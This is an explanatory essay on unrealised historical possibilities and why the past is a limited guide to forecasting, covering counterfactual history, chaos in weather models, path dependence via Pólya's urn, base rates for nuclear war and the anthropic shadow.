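# Unrealised historical possibilities and the difficulty of forecasting the future from the past

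## What an unrealised possibility is, and why it matters for forecasting

An unrealised possibility is an outcome that could have happened in the past but did not. Historians consider such outcomes when they ask why a war or a reform went one way and not another, and biologists do so when they compare the animals that exist with those that could have existed. Unrealised possibilities matter for forecasting because forecasters learn mostly from what has happened, which may be a small and partly accidental share of what could have happened. If so, the past is a poorer guide to the future than it looks, especially for new technology and for changes on the scale of the industrial revolution, which have few precedents. Philosophers, biologists, psychologists and economists have gathered evidence on this question, and they disagree.

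### Basic terms

In *The History of Contingency and Future-Oriented Thought* (2026), Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas at Cambridge, imagines stopping to buy a coffee and missing a bus as a result. Catching the bus is the unrealised possibility. The claim that he would have caught it if he had walked past the café is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. Missing the bus was also contingent. An outcome is contingent if it could have been otherwise had some earlier event, choice or accident differed.

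But suppose roadworks had blocked the route that morning, so that everyone reached work an hour late. Missing the bus would still be contingent, but arriving late would no longer depend on it. This is convergence, the tendency of different starting points or paths to lead to the same kind of outcome. The details of a morning can be contingent even when its result is convergent, and much of the dispute over forecasting is about whether a forecaster needs to know the details or the result.

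A historical example is the quarrel over music in the Protestant Reformation. Martin Luther welcomed music in church, but the Zurich reformer Huldrych Zwingli would not tolerate it. Dorschel argues in *Historische Konjunktive* ("Historical Subjunctives") that if Zwingli had prevailed throughout the Reformation, rather than only in a few Swiss cantons, there would be no sacred music by Heinrich Schütz or Johann Sebastian Bach. The music of central and northern Europe would have had to become thoroughly secular early on, a prospect Dorschel finds fascinating.

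Dorschel sets two conditions for discussing unrealised possibilities. First, a counterfactual must start from a point where the imagined course of events departs from the actual one, and the historian should state that point as exactly as possible. Second, the alternative must have been a real option at the time, not merely thinkable. Players have been able to press down a cluster of keys with the forearm since the first keyboard instruments of the late Middle Ages. But it would show poor historical judgement to regret the absence of such clusters from Haydn or Chopin, because an option enters the history of an art only when at least a few people find it artistically plausible. A comparable test for technology would be whether anyone at the time had the parts, the knowledge and a reason to build the thing. Without such a test, a list of unrealised possibilities would include things that never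 had a chance.

Dorschel also points out a logical error that makes the past look more orderly than it was. People conclude that an event was necessary because it happened, when its happening shows only that it was possible.

### How a possibility goes unrealised

Dorschel uses examples from music to distinguish five ways a possibility can go unrealised. The simplest is an unfulfilled intention, as when a composer meant to write something and did not. Dorschel distrusts bare declarations of intent for two reasons. Anyone can imagine a grander purpose behind a finished work, and some gap between plan and result is normal because a work of art takes shape in the making. Abandoned projects and stalled attempts that left traces are better evidence. They also guard against the smug assumption that whatever people gave up must have been flawed.

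A problem may stay unsolved, or people may overlook one of its solutions. In some periods central perspective seemed the natural way for painters to organise space. In others nobody thought of it, and in still others painters deliberately rejected it. Dorschel finds the scheme of problem and solution useful for technical matters such as tuning and metre, but nearly useless for single works. Brahms's Third Symphony, for example, is not the solution to any problem. The scheme therefore suits the history of technology better than the history of art.

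Other possibilities disappear because someone suppresses them. The Roman church drove out nearly all the other regional chant traditions in western Europe when it imposed a uniform liturgy, and Gregorian chant with it. Possibilities can also be lost without force, since choosing one thing means rejecting others, and outside of routine decisions people seldom know exactly what they are rejecting.

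Other losses come with a gain elsewhere. Between the early seventeenth century and the first half of the eighteenth, serious Italian opera lost most of its formal variety, until whole works consisted of little but recitative and arias of one fixed pattern. In return, audiences knew what to expect and singers had room to show off. Composers in each later century saw the change as a loss and tried to undo it. Dorschel rejects the consoling idea that every such loss must bring an equal gain.

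The five kinds of unrealised possibility leave different evidence. A suppressed practice leaves edicts, and a rejected option may leave the minutes of a meeting. A solution that nobody thought of leaves no record, so a search of the archives will undercount such solutions.

### From endless recurrence to Deep Possibility

Moynihan argues that for most of recorded history educated people believed that everything possible happens at some time. They had decent reasons to, though it may seem obvious that some possibilities are never realised. Aristotle held that people had "infinitely often" developed every art and science as far as it would go and then lost it again. Plato assumed that countless states had risen and perished, passing through every degree of good and bad government. He thought that even the ideal city of the *Republic* had existed in the infinite past, or existed now in some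 region out of sight.

These remarks rested on a definition in which the necessary is what always happens, the impossible is what never happens, and the possible is what sometimes happens. By that definition, a possibility that never comes about is a contradiction in terms. Aristotle used the definition to argue that nothing that has always existed can perish, because if its destruction were possible, it would already have happened.

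If everything possible happens at some time, and the past had no beginning, then everything possible has already happened, and a long enough chronicle would list it all. A forecaster would still have to work out which item came next, but it would already be on the list. On Moynihan's reading, this is why Thucydides expected a history of one Greek war to instruct readers indefinitely. The belief also fitted experience, because material life hardly changed within a lifetime and nobody had yet assembled the worldwide record of fossils and ruins that would show humanity to be a recent arrival.

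Moynihan uses a distinction from physics to describe what changed. An ergodic system visits all its possible states and, given enough time, returns to each of them, so its distant future looks like its distant past. A non-ergodic system can enter a state it cannot leave, such as extinction for a species, and so lose access to others for good.

Specialists dispute parts of this account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Modality* (1999), Aristotle never defined possibility by frequency outright, and the determinism that follows from the frequency view led him to look for ways to speak of single possibilities that go unrealised. (His example was a cloak that someone could cut up but that wears out first.) Moynihan credits the idea of simultaneous alternatives to medieval theologians who wanted to protect God's freedom to have made a different world,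 above all John Duns Scotus, who around 1300 called an event contingent if its opposite "could be actual at the very moment it occurs". In Moynihan's view, this idea had to come before the mathematics of probability, which began when Gerolamo Cardano, around 1550, treated each throw of the dice as one member of a set of possible throws. Marenbon (2023), in *Medieval Modalities*, denies that there was any such medieval turning point and argues that Scotus never built a theory of alternative worlds. These disputes don't affect the argument about forecasting, which depends on how much is possible rather than on when people noticed it.

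By the seventeenth century, writers were at least toying with the idea that this world's history could have gone differently. Around 1650, Blaise Pascal remarked that if Cleopatra's nose had been different, so that Mark Antony had not fallen in love, the whole face of the earth would have changed. Yet he thought that human inventions come and go from age to age, with nothing truly new among them. In *The Media & Morphospace of History*, an essay in the magazine FARSIGHT, Moynihan describes how Sir Thomas Browne wondered what would have happened if Alexander the Great had marched against Rome instead of Persia. Browne then dismissed the idea on the grounds that Rome had to prevail so that a Roman judge could sentence Christ.

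In a fragment of 1715, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz tried to count the possible histories of the earth. He supposed that a book of 100 million letters could hold one year of public history. The number of such books is finite, so the number of possible yearly histories is too, which means that new histories must eventually run out and old ones repeat, including the reign of Louis XIV. With a book of 10¹⁷ letters, enough to record a year in the lives of a billion people, private lives would also repeat, and Leibniz would again be living in Hannover and writing the same letters to the same friends.

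Leibniz's arithmetic is sound, but it supports less than he concluded from it. With a 26-letter alphabet, the number of possible books of the shorter kind is 26 to the power of 100 million, which is about 141 million digits long. The age of the universe in years has eleven digits. Even in endless time, the count guarantees only that some year must eventually recur, not that every possible year will occur. In a world of limited age, a number of histories this large might as well be infinite, because nearly all of them will stay unrealised.

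In 1857 the French philosopher Charles Renouvier wrote one of the first book-length alternative histories, an account of European civilisation as it might have been. Charles Darwin's *Origin of Species* appeared two years later. Earlier naturalists had generally assumed that every species that could exist did exist at some time. Georges Buffon thought that if all life died at once, nature would produce the same general plan and the same varieties again. On Darwin's theory, a species needs an unbroken line of ancestors, so an extinct species does not come back, and life looks as it does because a few lineages bred while others, equally possible, never arose.

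Twentieth-century biologists estimated the gap between what is possible and what exists. In 1932 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane estimated, as Moynihan reports in the FARSIGHT essay, that a trillion years would be too short to breed one of every possible variety of the common fruit fly. In the 1960s the palaeontologist David Raup used an IBM computer to map the shapes that a sea snail's shell could take, and found that real shells fill only a small region of the map. Raup called such a map a morphospace. Moynihan calls the general lesson Deep Possibility, the recognition that far more is possible than is actual, and that this may always be so. The name ranks this discovery with those of Deep Space, revealed by the telescope, and Deep Time, revealed by geologists.

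The biological counts show that what exists is a tiny part of what one can describe, but not how much of the rest could ever have come about. An empty region of Raup's map may hold shells that evolution happened not to produce, or shells that would kill the snail. A deadly shell is thinkable, but it is not an unrealised possibility in Dorschel's stricter sense.

### How forecasters use the past

Forecasters make predictions from the historical record mainly by comparing cases. A historical analogy is an inference that a present case will develop as a past one did because the two are alike in some respects. For example, someone might argue that a new general-purpose machine will take decades to change factories because electric motors did. A more statistical method starts with a reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster groups with a new case to estimate the probability of an outcome.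 The base rate is how often that outcome occurred within the class. If 12 of 40 comparable building projects finished on time, the base rate is 30%, and a forecaster may reasonably start there. Deciding which cases are comparable is a separate difficulty.

Calibration measures a forecaster's success by how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts, because a single event can't show whether a forecaster is well or badly calibrated.

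Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, is hard to forecast with any of these tools. The definition relies on only two past cases. An outcome that has never occurred has a base rate of zero in any class of past cases, and a forecaster who takes that zero literally returns to the old definition of the impossible as what never happens.

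### The central argument

The argument that unrealised possibilities limit what the past can teach runs as follows.

1. At many times in the past, several different outcomes were open.
2. Only one of them came about each time, and the record describes that one far more fully than the rest.
3. Forecasters draw their analogies, base rates and trends from this record.
4. A single path does not show which of its features would have appeared on other paths too, and which arose by accident.
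5. Forecasters may therefore mistake accident for law, and may overlook outcomes that have no precedent.

Someone who knew the Reformation only from Lutheran Germany might conclude that Protestantism produces great church music, mistaking the influence of Luther's taste for a law of religious history. Comparison with the Swiss cantons that followed Zwingli, who removed music from worship, would correct the mistake. Because history has run in many places at once, comparison can recover some of what a single path hides, which weakens the argument that unrealised possibilities make forecasting difficult. The argument is strongest where there is nothing to compare, as with a change that happens only once and affects the whole world.

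In *Thinking Historically about the Future*, Gilman concedes that outcomes often feel "over-determined" to historians, as though structural forces had outweighed people's choices and the contingency of events. Gilman calls it bad history to treat even the French Revolution as inevitable, but predicts that some future historian will still explain why 2026 more or less had to turn out as it did. Some outcomes may look over-determined because they were, and one practitioner's observations don't show how often the impression is wrong.

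It is a truism that only one outcome came about, and a point of logic that one path cannot by itself separate law from accident. The remaining claims are empirical. Researchers can run the same process many times to measure how much its outcomes differ, and use case studies to look for outcomes that were open at particular moments. Psychologists can test for hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to judge it as having been more foreseeable than it was. To find out whether any of this makes actual forecasts worse, researchers can examine forecasters' track records and run tests that give human or machine forecasters only what people knew at the time.

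### The reply from convergence

Critics can accept the counts of possibilities and still reject the argument's conclusion, because the possibilities may not all be likely. If a fair coin is tossed 100 times, there are about 10³⁰ possible sequences of heads and tails, and almost all of them will never occur. No one can predict the sequence, but the number of heads will fall between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time. A forecaster who had seen only one run of 100 tosses would have learned a good deal about how many heads to expect in the next run, but almost nothing about their order.

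If history resembles the coins, its broad course may be predictable however much its details vary. Darwin believed something similar about evolution. In an 1860 letter, he guessed that if every vertebrate except the reptiles died out, the reptiles would after "millions of ages" become as highly developed as mammals, and possibly more intellectual. Evidence that an asteroid helped kill the dinosaurs built up from the 1980s, and Moynihan thinks it undermined such confidence, because without that accident nothing like humans might ever have appeared. The asteroid shows that chance redirected the history of life, but we can't tell from one run of evolution whether another lineage would have become intelligent without it.

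Coin tosses are predictable in aggregate because no toss affects the next. But many historical processes are path-dependent, which means that early events, even small ones, have a lasting effect on which outcome is reached. Accidents then add up instead of cancelling out. A forecaster therefore has to consider both how the process works and how detailed the prediction must be. In 1525, for example, one could safely have predicted that northern Europeans would still be making music two centuries later, but whether they would make it in church depended on which reformer won.

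## Theoretical arguments that the future cannot be read off the past

Four theoretical arguments suggest that even a full record of the past might be a poor guide to the future. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that history depends on discoveries that nobody can know in advance. Meteorologists found that small errors in measuring the present can grow until they make a forecast useless. Economists described processes in which early accidents permanently determine the outcome. The fourth argument is that forecasters must estimate the risk of events that have never happened with no past cases to draw on. None of these arguments rules out forecasting altogether, and each depends on assumptions that may not hold in a given case.

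### Popper on the growth of knowledge

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked what he called historicism, the belief that social scientists can discover laws of historical development and use them to predict what comes next. His chief example was Marxism, with its fixed sequence from feudalism through capitalism to socialism. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, works through the five steps to which Popper reduced his case:

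1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history, meaning a science of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore the historicists' main aim is misconceived.

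McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth would end in mass starvation. Malthus could not allow for later advances in farming and birth control because nobody had made them yet. Publishing a forecast also adds to people's knowledge, which may make the forecast false. Capitalists, for example, could read Marx's prediction of how their system would collapse and change their practices to prevent it.

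The argument depends mostly on its second step. Popper defended it briefly by saying that if knowledge grows at all, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". A blog post from the University of Turku (2020) gives the example of general relativity. Anyone who predicted the theory in 1901, in enough detail to say what it was, would have needed Einstein's field equations, so the theory would already have existed.

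Popper also claimed to have a formal proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his summary of it. For example, a machine built to print tomorrow the opposite of whatever it forecasts today cannot correctly forecast its own output. The biologist John Maynard Smith, reviewing Popper's later book *The Open Universe* in the London Review of Books, found it reasonable that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty. But forecasters rarely need certainty, and a proof about complete self-prediction does not rule out giving a discovery a 70% chance.

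The usual objection to Popper is that one can predict that people will solve a problem without knowing the solution. *Popper and the Course of History*, an article in Mises Wire, mentions people who predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build a set. They described what the invention would do, which is enough for many purposes. For example, a planner can account for cheaper batteries without knowing their chemistry.

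This objection succeeds against the strict form of Popper's second step, but it covers only problems that people have already recognised. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 while studying something else, and nobody had been looking for them. Even when a problem is recognised, forecasters can't predict from that alone when someone will solve it. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that researchers would learn to control fusion energy within twenty years, but he was wrong by decades.

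The Mises Wire article also accuses Popper of making his conclusion true by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that we lack now, then we must lack it now, but the definition can't show that there will be any. The article accepts that there will be, because past centuries produced so much knowledge that no one anticipated. That reason is sensible, but it is an inference from history. Popper's case against predicting the future from the past therefore relies on at least one lesson from the past, that discoveries keep surprising people.

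Herbert Marcuse raised a different difficulty in Partisan Review (1959). He argued that scientific knowledge changes history only once a society accepts it, which happens when it suits the society's needs and capabilities. Observers can see trends in those needs and capabilities and project them. Marcuse's point is stronger for the spread of inventions than for their discovery. Demand may help to predict which of several existing drugs doctors will adopt, but people wanted a cure for infections for thousands of years before anyone found antibiotics.

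Popper limited his conclusion. He allowed that economists can predict what will follow under stated conditions, and ruled out predicting historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge may influence them. The number of 70-year-olds in a country 20 years from now depends mostly on how many 50-year-olds live there today, and a little on medical discoveries. The work those people will do depends much more on new knowledge. Popper's argument therefore applies most strongly to long-range forecasts of technology, but it provides no way to measure how strongly.

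### Alternatives that nobody has thought of

Popper was concerned with knowledge that people don't yet have. In *Limits of conceivability in the study of the future*, Virmajoki (2022) draws on three debates in the philosophy of science to ask whether forecasters can even think of the alternatives they ought to consider.

One argument began with the philosopher Kyle Stanford. Scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory because they could think of only one or a few that fitted the evidence. Their successors then thought of a radically different theory that the old evidence would have supported just as well. This happened in mechanics from Aristotle to Descartes, then to Newton, and then to modern physics. Stanford concludes that today's theories probably also have serious rivals that nobody has thought of.

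The philosopher Stathis Psillos replies that modern theories are more precise and have survived harder tests, so the failures of earlier theories may belong to a different reference class. Stanford answers that present-day science may be worse at finding radical alternatives, because specialisation and the way funders award grants make it risky to look for them. Counting past scientific revolutions cannot settle the dispute, because the two disagree about which ones to include.

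The second debate is about counterfactuals. Luca Tambolo observed that when historians imagine a different history of science, they usually end up with something close to the science we have. They use present science to judge whether each step is plausible, and so reintroduce the results they are trying to imagine away. If Robert Millikan had not measured the charge of the electron, for instance, someone else would have done so with identical electrons. Virmajoki contrasts this with a world in which Hitler never took power, where the circumstances of 1939 might never have recurred. But our sense of which circumstances recur also comes from present beliefs. Historians and forecasters use the same beliefs to decide what could vary, so writing alternative histories will not by itself free a forecaster from those beliefs.

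The third debate concerns what philosophers call the "put up or shut up" challenge. Anyone who thinks that science could have gone differently and succeeded equally well must produce the alternative science. One candidate is David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics, which makes exactly the same predictions as the standard version. Defenders of inevitability can still say that physicists will eventually find a reason to prefer one of the two, and they can give the same kind of answer to any other candidate. Léna Soler, whose account Virmajoki follows, adds that scientific institutions seldom fund rival programmes, so the shortage of alternatives may reflect funding decisions rather than nature.

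Virmajoki also criticises a rule that the historian Niall Ferguson proposed, under which historians should consider only alternatives that people at the time can be shown to have considered. At the end of the nineteenth century some physicists thought that their subject had no fundamental changes left in it. Relativity and quantum theory followed within a few decades. What people once thought possible is evidence about what was possible, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Dorschel's demand that a few people must have found an option artistically plausible suits music, where the option partly consists of someone's wanting it. For physics or engineering it would leave out too much. (The philosopher Arthur Danto made a related point about historians, who describe events in terms that only later events supply.)

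Together, these debates make it likely that any forecaster's list of outcomes is incomplete. They do not show how much probability to assign to the missing outcomes, and an outcome that nobody has conceived may never have had a chance of happening.

### Errors that double

A forecaster who can list every outcome may still not know which will happen, because small differences in the present can lead to large ones later. Edward Lorenz (1972), in *Predictability*, asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. Since nobody can run the real atmosphere twice, Lorenz relied on computer simulations. Researchers run a model from two slightly different starting points, treat one run as the weather and the other as the forecast, and watch the gap between them grow.

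If an error starts at size *e* and doubles every *T* days, it reaches the largest tolerable size *L* after *T* × log₂(*L*/*e*) days. Suppose that errors double every two days and that meteorologists make their measurements ten times more accurate. The smaller initial error needs log₂ 10, or about 3.32, more doublings to reach *L*, which extends the forecast by about 6.6 days. Each further tenfold improvement adds only another 6.6 days, so measurements a hundred times more accurate extend the forecast by about 13 days in total.

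Lorenz thought that errors in the large features of the weather double in about three days, but errors in small features, such as the positions of single clouds, double within hours. After a day or so, these small errors start to cause errors in the large features. Halving the errors in the fine detail would therefore extend a forecast by only hours or less. If only the errors in the large features mattered, reducing them tenfold would extend it by ten days, and better instruments would be enough to produce good forecasts several weeks ahead.

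This is a more serious obstacle than simple doubling. Suppose the first halving of the error gains three days, and each further halving gains half as much as the one before. The total gain can never exceed six days, however good the instruments become. According to Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, popular accounts usually attach the name "butterfly effect" to an earlier three-variable model of Lorenz's, although he first described the effect in the 1972 talk.

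Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, used one of the best weather models then in use to test how much a tenfold reduction in starting errors would extend forecasts. For each of six dates, they ran ten 20-day forecasts with realistic errors in the starting conditions and ten more with errors a tenth as large. The smaller errors extended useful forecasts from about ten days to up to 15. In the case of a severe cold spell in northern Europe in January 2016, forecasts made 15 days ahead from almost identical starting conditions disagreed with one another about as much as randomly chosen weather for the season.

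Machine learning has complicated this argument. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, an AI weather model, until its forecasts matched the weather that had followed each of 732 starting times in 2020. The adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and in some cases the forecasts still had some skill after 30 days. Vonich and Hakim needed to know the outcome to find the right starting conditions, so they showed that such conditions exist, but not that anyone could find them in time to make a forecast. When they gave the same starting conditions to a different model, the error fell by at most 21%, so part of the adjustment must have compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

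Ordinary AI weather forecasts challenge pessimism about learning from the past more directly. One earlier estimate was that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take about 10³⁰ years of data. Yet *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI models trained on about 40 years of data now outperform the best physics-based models on many common measures. The old estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day when the whole atmosphere looked nearly the same as today. Neural networks instead fit a general rule for how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, and they can apply what they learn from one region to another.

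Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a further reason in the training data, which leave out small, fast-changing detail. They trained 12 networks on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. The network trained on complete data reproduced the rapid growth of errors, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of a network trained on coarse data. The same thing happened with Pangu-Weather, a widely used AI model. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the one-hour version gave them for only 2.0 days.

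Forecasters can thus do better by ignoring detail when they need only the broad pattern. But AI weather models do poorly on extremes that have no precedent in their training data, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether the missing detail partly explains this. Success at forecasting recurring weather is therefore weak evidence that transformative change, which almost never recurs, can be forecast.

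### Why averages can stay predictable

Lorenz argued that if a butterfly's flap can cause a tornado, it can equally well prevent one. Over the years, such disturbances should alter the order in which tornadoes occur but not how many there are, so he did not think that butterflies change the climate. He also suggested that weekly average temperatures and rainfall might be predictable further ahead than the daily weather.

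A simple rule can produce numbers that are hard to predict individually but have predictable averages. One such rule takes a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by one minus itself, multiplies the result by four, and repeats. Starting from 0.3 gives 0.84 and then about 0.54. The gap between two nearby runs doubles on average at every step, so runs that begin a millionth apart are unrelated after about 20 steps. Yet almost every run, if it is long enough, averages one half and spends a third of its steps above 0.75. The rule determines how often the numbers fall in each part of the range, whatever order the starting point puts them in.

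The IPCC's *What is the Relationship between Climate Change and Weather?* (2007) explains why scientists can project the climate 50 years ahead when they can't predict the weather a few weeks ahead. Climate is average weather, which depends on how much energy the Earth absorbs and gives off, and physicists can calculate how greenhouse gases change that. Similarly, nobody can say when a particular man will die, but the average age of death for men in industrialised countries was about 75.

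Forecasting the future from the past requires two conditions. The system must keep returning to the same range of states, which Moynihan calls being ergodic, and the forecaster must know how the background conditions will change. Climate scientists can calculate the effect of carbon dioxide, but economists cannot calculate the effect of inventions that nobody has made. Even the IPCC's example, an average age of death of 75, depends on medicine, and an actuary in 1800 with perfect records could not have predicted it.

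### Path dependence and the Pólya urn

In some processes even the averages depend on early accidents. In the 1980s the economist W. Brian Arthur studied markets in which a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it, as telephones do. Suppose that half of all buyers value technology A at 10 and technology B at 6, that the other half have the opposite tastes, and that each earlier buyer of a technology adds 1 to its value for everyone. Buyers arrive in random order. At first they all choose the technology that suits their tastes, so the lead rises and falls at random. But once one technology is five buyers ahead, every buyer chooses it, including those whose tastes favour the other, and its lead can only grow.

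With these numbers the market tips after 25 buyers on average. An economist who knew the rule could predict that one technology would take over, but not which. Afterwards, someone who saw only the winner might credit its quality, although the two technologies were equally good. In other versions of Arthur's model the worse technology can win. (Economists still dispute whether the QWERTY keyboard is a real example.)

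The simplest mathematical model of path dependence is an urn that George Pólya studied in the 1920s. It starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats. Each draw makes the drawn colour more likely next time.

After three draws, the person has added between zero and three red balls. The chance of three reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 1/4. Two reds and a blue can be drawn in three orders, each with a probability of 1/12 (for red, red, blue, 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4), so their combined probability is also 1/4. Swapping the colours shows that one red and zero reds each have a probability of 1/4 too. The table compares the urn with a fair coin.

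| Reds in three draws or tosses | Pólya urn | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

After 100 draws, every number of added reds from 0 to 100 is equally likely, whereas the number of heads in 100 coin tosses is predictable because it clusters around 50.

In any single run of the urn, the share of red nevertheless settles. After 1,000 draws, one more ball changes it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If the share has settled near 70%, it will stay close to 70% for the next thousand draws, and someone who extends the trend will forecast very well. That person may also come to believe that every urn settles near 70%, though the next could settle at 15%.

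More data from the same run will not correct the mistake. Bruno de Finetti's work on probability implies that the urn behaves exactly as if someone had picked a bias at random, with every bias equally likely, and then tossed a coin with that bias forever. So no statistical test on the colours from one run can distinguish an urn that happened to settle at 70% red from a coin whose chance of red was 70% from the start. Distinguishing them requires observing several runs or examining how the process works.

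Feedback can also make outcomes converge. If the person adds a ball of the opposite colour after each draw, the share of red tends towards one half, whatever the first few draws were. Arthur and the mathematicians Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski analysed a general family of such urns, in which the rule may allow one final share or several. Path dependence and convergence can therefore come from very similar mechanisms. To know which applies to an industry, a historian has to find out whether success there led to more success or attracted competitors who reduced it.

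### The chance of something that has never happened

Pólya's urn also gives a formula for estimating the chance of an event without precedent. After *n* draws, of which *s* were red, the urn contains *s* + 1 red balls out of *n* + 2, so the chance of red on the next draw is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Pierre-Simon Laplace derived the same formula, now called the rule of succession, in the eighteenth century. He instead assumed that an event has some fixed but unknown chance of happening on each occasion, and that every value of that chance is equally likely before there is any evidence.

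No one has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If each of the 81 years to August 2026 counts as one occasion without the event, *n* is 81 and *s* is 0, which gives a chance of 1/83, or about 1.2%, that a nuclear weapon will be used in war in the next year. On the same assumptions, the chance of at least one such use in the next ten years is about 11%.

The 81 quiet years also limit how high the risk could plausibly be. If the yearly risk is *p*, the chance of 81 quiet years is (1 − *p*)⁸¹. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3.6%, which is therefore the 95% upper bound. The record gives no useful lower bound. A yearly risk of 1% would produce 81 quiet years 44% of the time, and a risk of 0.1% would do so 92% of the time, so the record is only weak evidence for one over the other, even though they differ by a factor of ten.

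These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The risk is the same every year. In reality it must have been higher during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 than in most years since, and historians' work on near misses bears on how much it varied.
- Each year is independent of the others. A long peace might make peace more secure, or make leaders careless.
- Every possible risk was equally likely at the outset. This amounts to expecting nuclear war in the first year with a probability of one half. Another standard starting point, which the statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed, gives 0.6% a year instead of 1.2%.
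- The count starts just after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Treating 1945 as one year with nuclear war and the 81 that followed as years without gives 2/84, or 2.4%.

Reasonable choices therefore change the estimate by a factor of four. The calculation still rules out a risk of 10% a year and shows that a clean record does not justify complacency. But whether it puts the risk nearer 0.1% or 1% depends mostly on the assumptions. A forecaster will learn more from evidence about command systems and past crises than from another quiet year.

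### The anthropic shadow

Some catastrophes would leave nobody to record them. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that the historical record therefore makes the world look safer than it is. They called this effect the anthropic shadow.

If 1,000 planets each have a 50% chance of a catastrophe in a given period, and nine catastrophes in ten kill everyone, then about 500 planets will have no catastrophe, 450 will lose all their inhabitants and 50 will have survivors. Of the 550 planets still inhabited, only 50, or 9%, will have a catastrophe in their records. Inhabitants who used that frequency to estimate the risk would arrive at 9% instead of 50%, and the error would be larger if a greater share of catastrophes killed everyone.

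Critics accept this count but deny that it should change anyone's estimate. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argued that histories nobody could observe do not create a bias like ordinary survivorship bias. If we add 1,000 safe planets, where catastrophes never happen, a quiet record occurs on all of them and on 500 dangerous ones. People with a quiet record should therefore put the odds that their planet is safe at two to one. An indestructible observer watching from outside would give the same odds, so survivors who count their own survival as evidence need no correction.

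The anthropic shadow appears only if people disregard their survival as evidence because they were bound to observe it. They would then compare the 100% of survivors on safe planets who have a quiet record with the 91% on dangerous planets who do, and learn almost nothing from their own quiet record about which kind of planet they live on. John Leslie's firing squad story suggests that disregarding survival is a mistake. A prisoner who survives a firing squad of 50 marksmen could not have observed his own death, but he still has excellent reason to think that they meant to miss.

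Defenders of the shadow can reply that the prisoner existed before the shots, whereas nobody living today would have existed if an asteroid had wiped out our ancestors. Philosophers disagree about whether one's own existence counts as evidence in such cases, and the disagreement may matter for asteroids and other ancient risks. It matters much less for nuclear war, because people were alive in 1945 and could have asked what they should believe if 81 years passed without one. A nuclear war would also probably leave survivors. If nine out of ten catastrophes in the example spared some people, 47% of inhabited planets would have a catastrophe in their records, close to the true 50%. The critics therefore have the better case on nuclear war, and the 1.2% estimate needs no large correction for survivorship, though its other assumptions are still doubtful.

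### How contingent history really is

Theory describes what would follow if history worked like the weather, draws from an urn, or a series of coin tosses. It cannot identify which of these a particular stretch of history resembles, because that depends on facts such as how strongly early success reinforced itself, how much an outcome depended on a discovery, and how soon someone else would have made that discovery.

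Virmajoki shows that argument alone can do little to settle how much of history could have been different. People who regard the present as inevitable until someone proves otherwise will dismiss each imagined alternative, and people who regard the future as open will accept many of them. Each side starts by assuming an answer. More evidence from the one history we have would not help them, but a second history would, just as a second urn would help show whether the first had to settle at 70%.

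## Experiments that run the same process many times

Researchers can rerun some small processes many times, though not history itself. They have grown bacteria from one ancestor in a dozen flasks, released the same songs to separate audiences, and restarted a computer game a thousand times from one saved position. The spread of results shows how much the starting conditions left undetermined. In most of these experiments, the broad results repeated but the details varied, sometimes including details that people care about a great deal, such as which song became the biggest hit.

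### Gould and Conway Morris on replaying the tape of life

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life like a tape to some point in the distant past and letting it play again. He doubted that even a million replays would produce anything like *Homo sapiens*. As Blount, Lenski and Losos point out in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (2018), Gould used this image for two different experiments. Sometimes he meant restarting from identical conditions, which would test whether chance events along the way can change the result, and sometimes he meant altering a small detail at the start. He thought nobody could perform either one.

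Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist at Cambridge, expects that replays of evolution would turn out much alike. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, argues that only a few ways of living work well, so separate lineages keep arriving at them. Poisonous frogs evolved independently in Madagascar and in the American tropics. Flight evolved at least twice, and perhaps four times, among the theropods, the two-legged dinosaurs from which birds descend. Theropods all inherited the same body plan, but Conway Morris argues that this plan also evolved more than once, so flight was not the only step that repeated. Palaeontologists at first mistook *Shuvosaurus*, a reptile from a different lineage, for a dinosaur.

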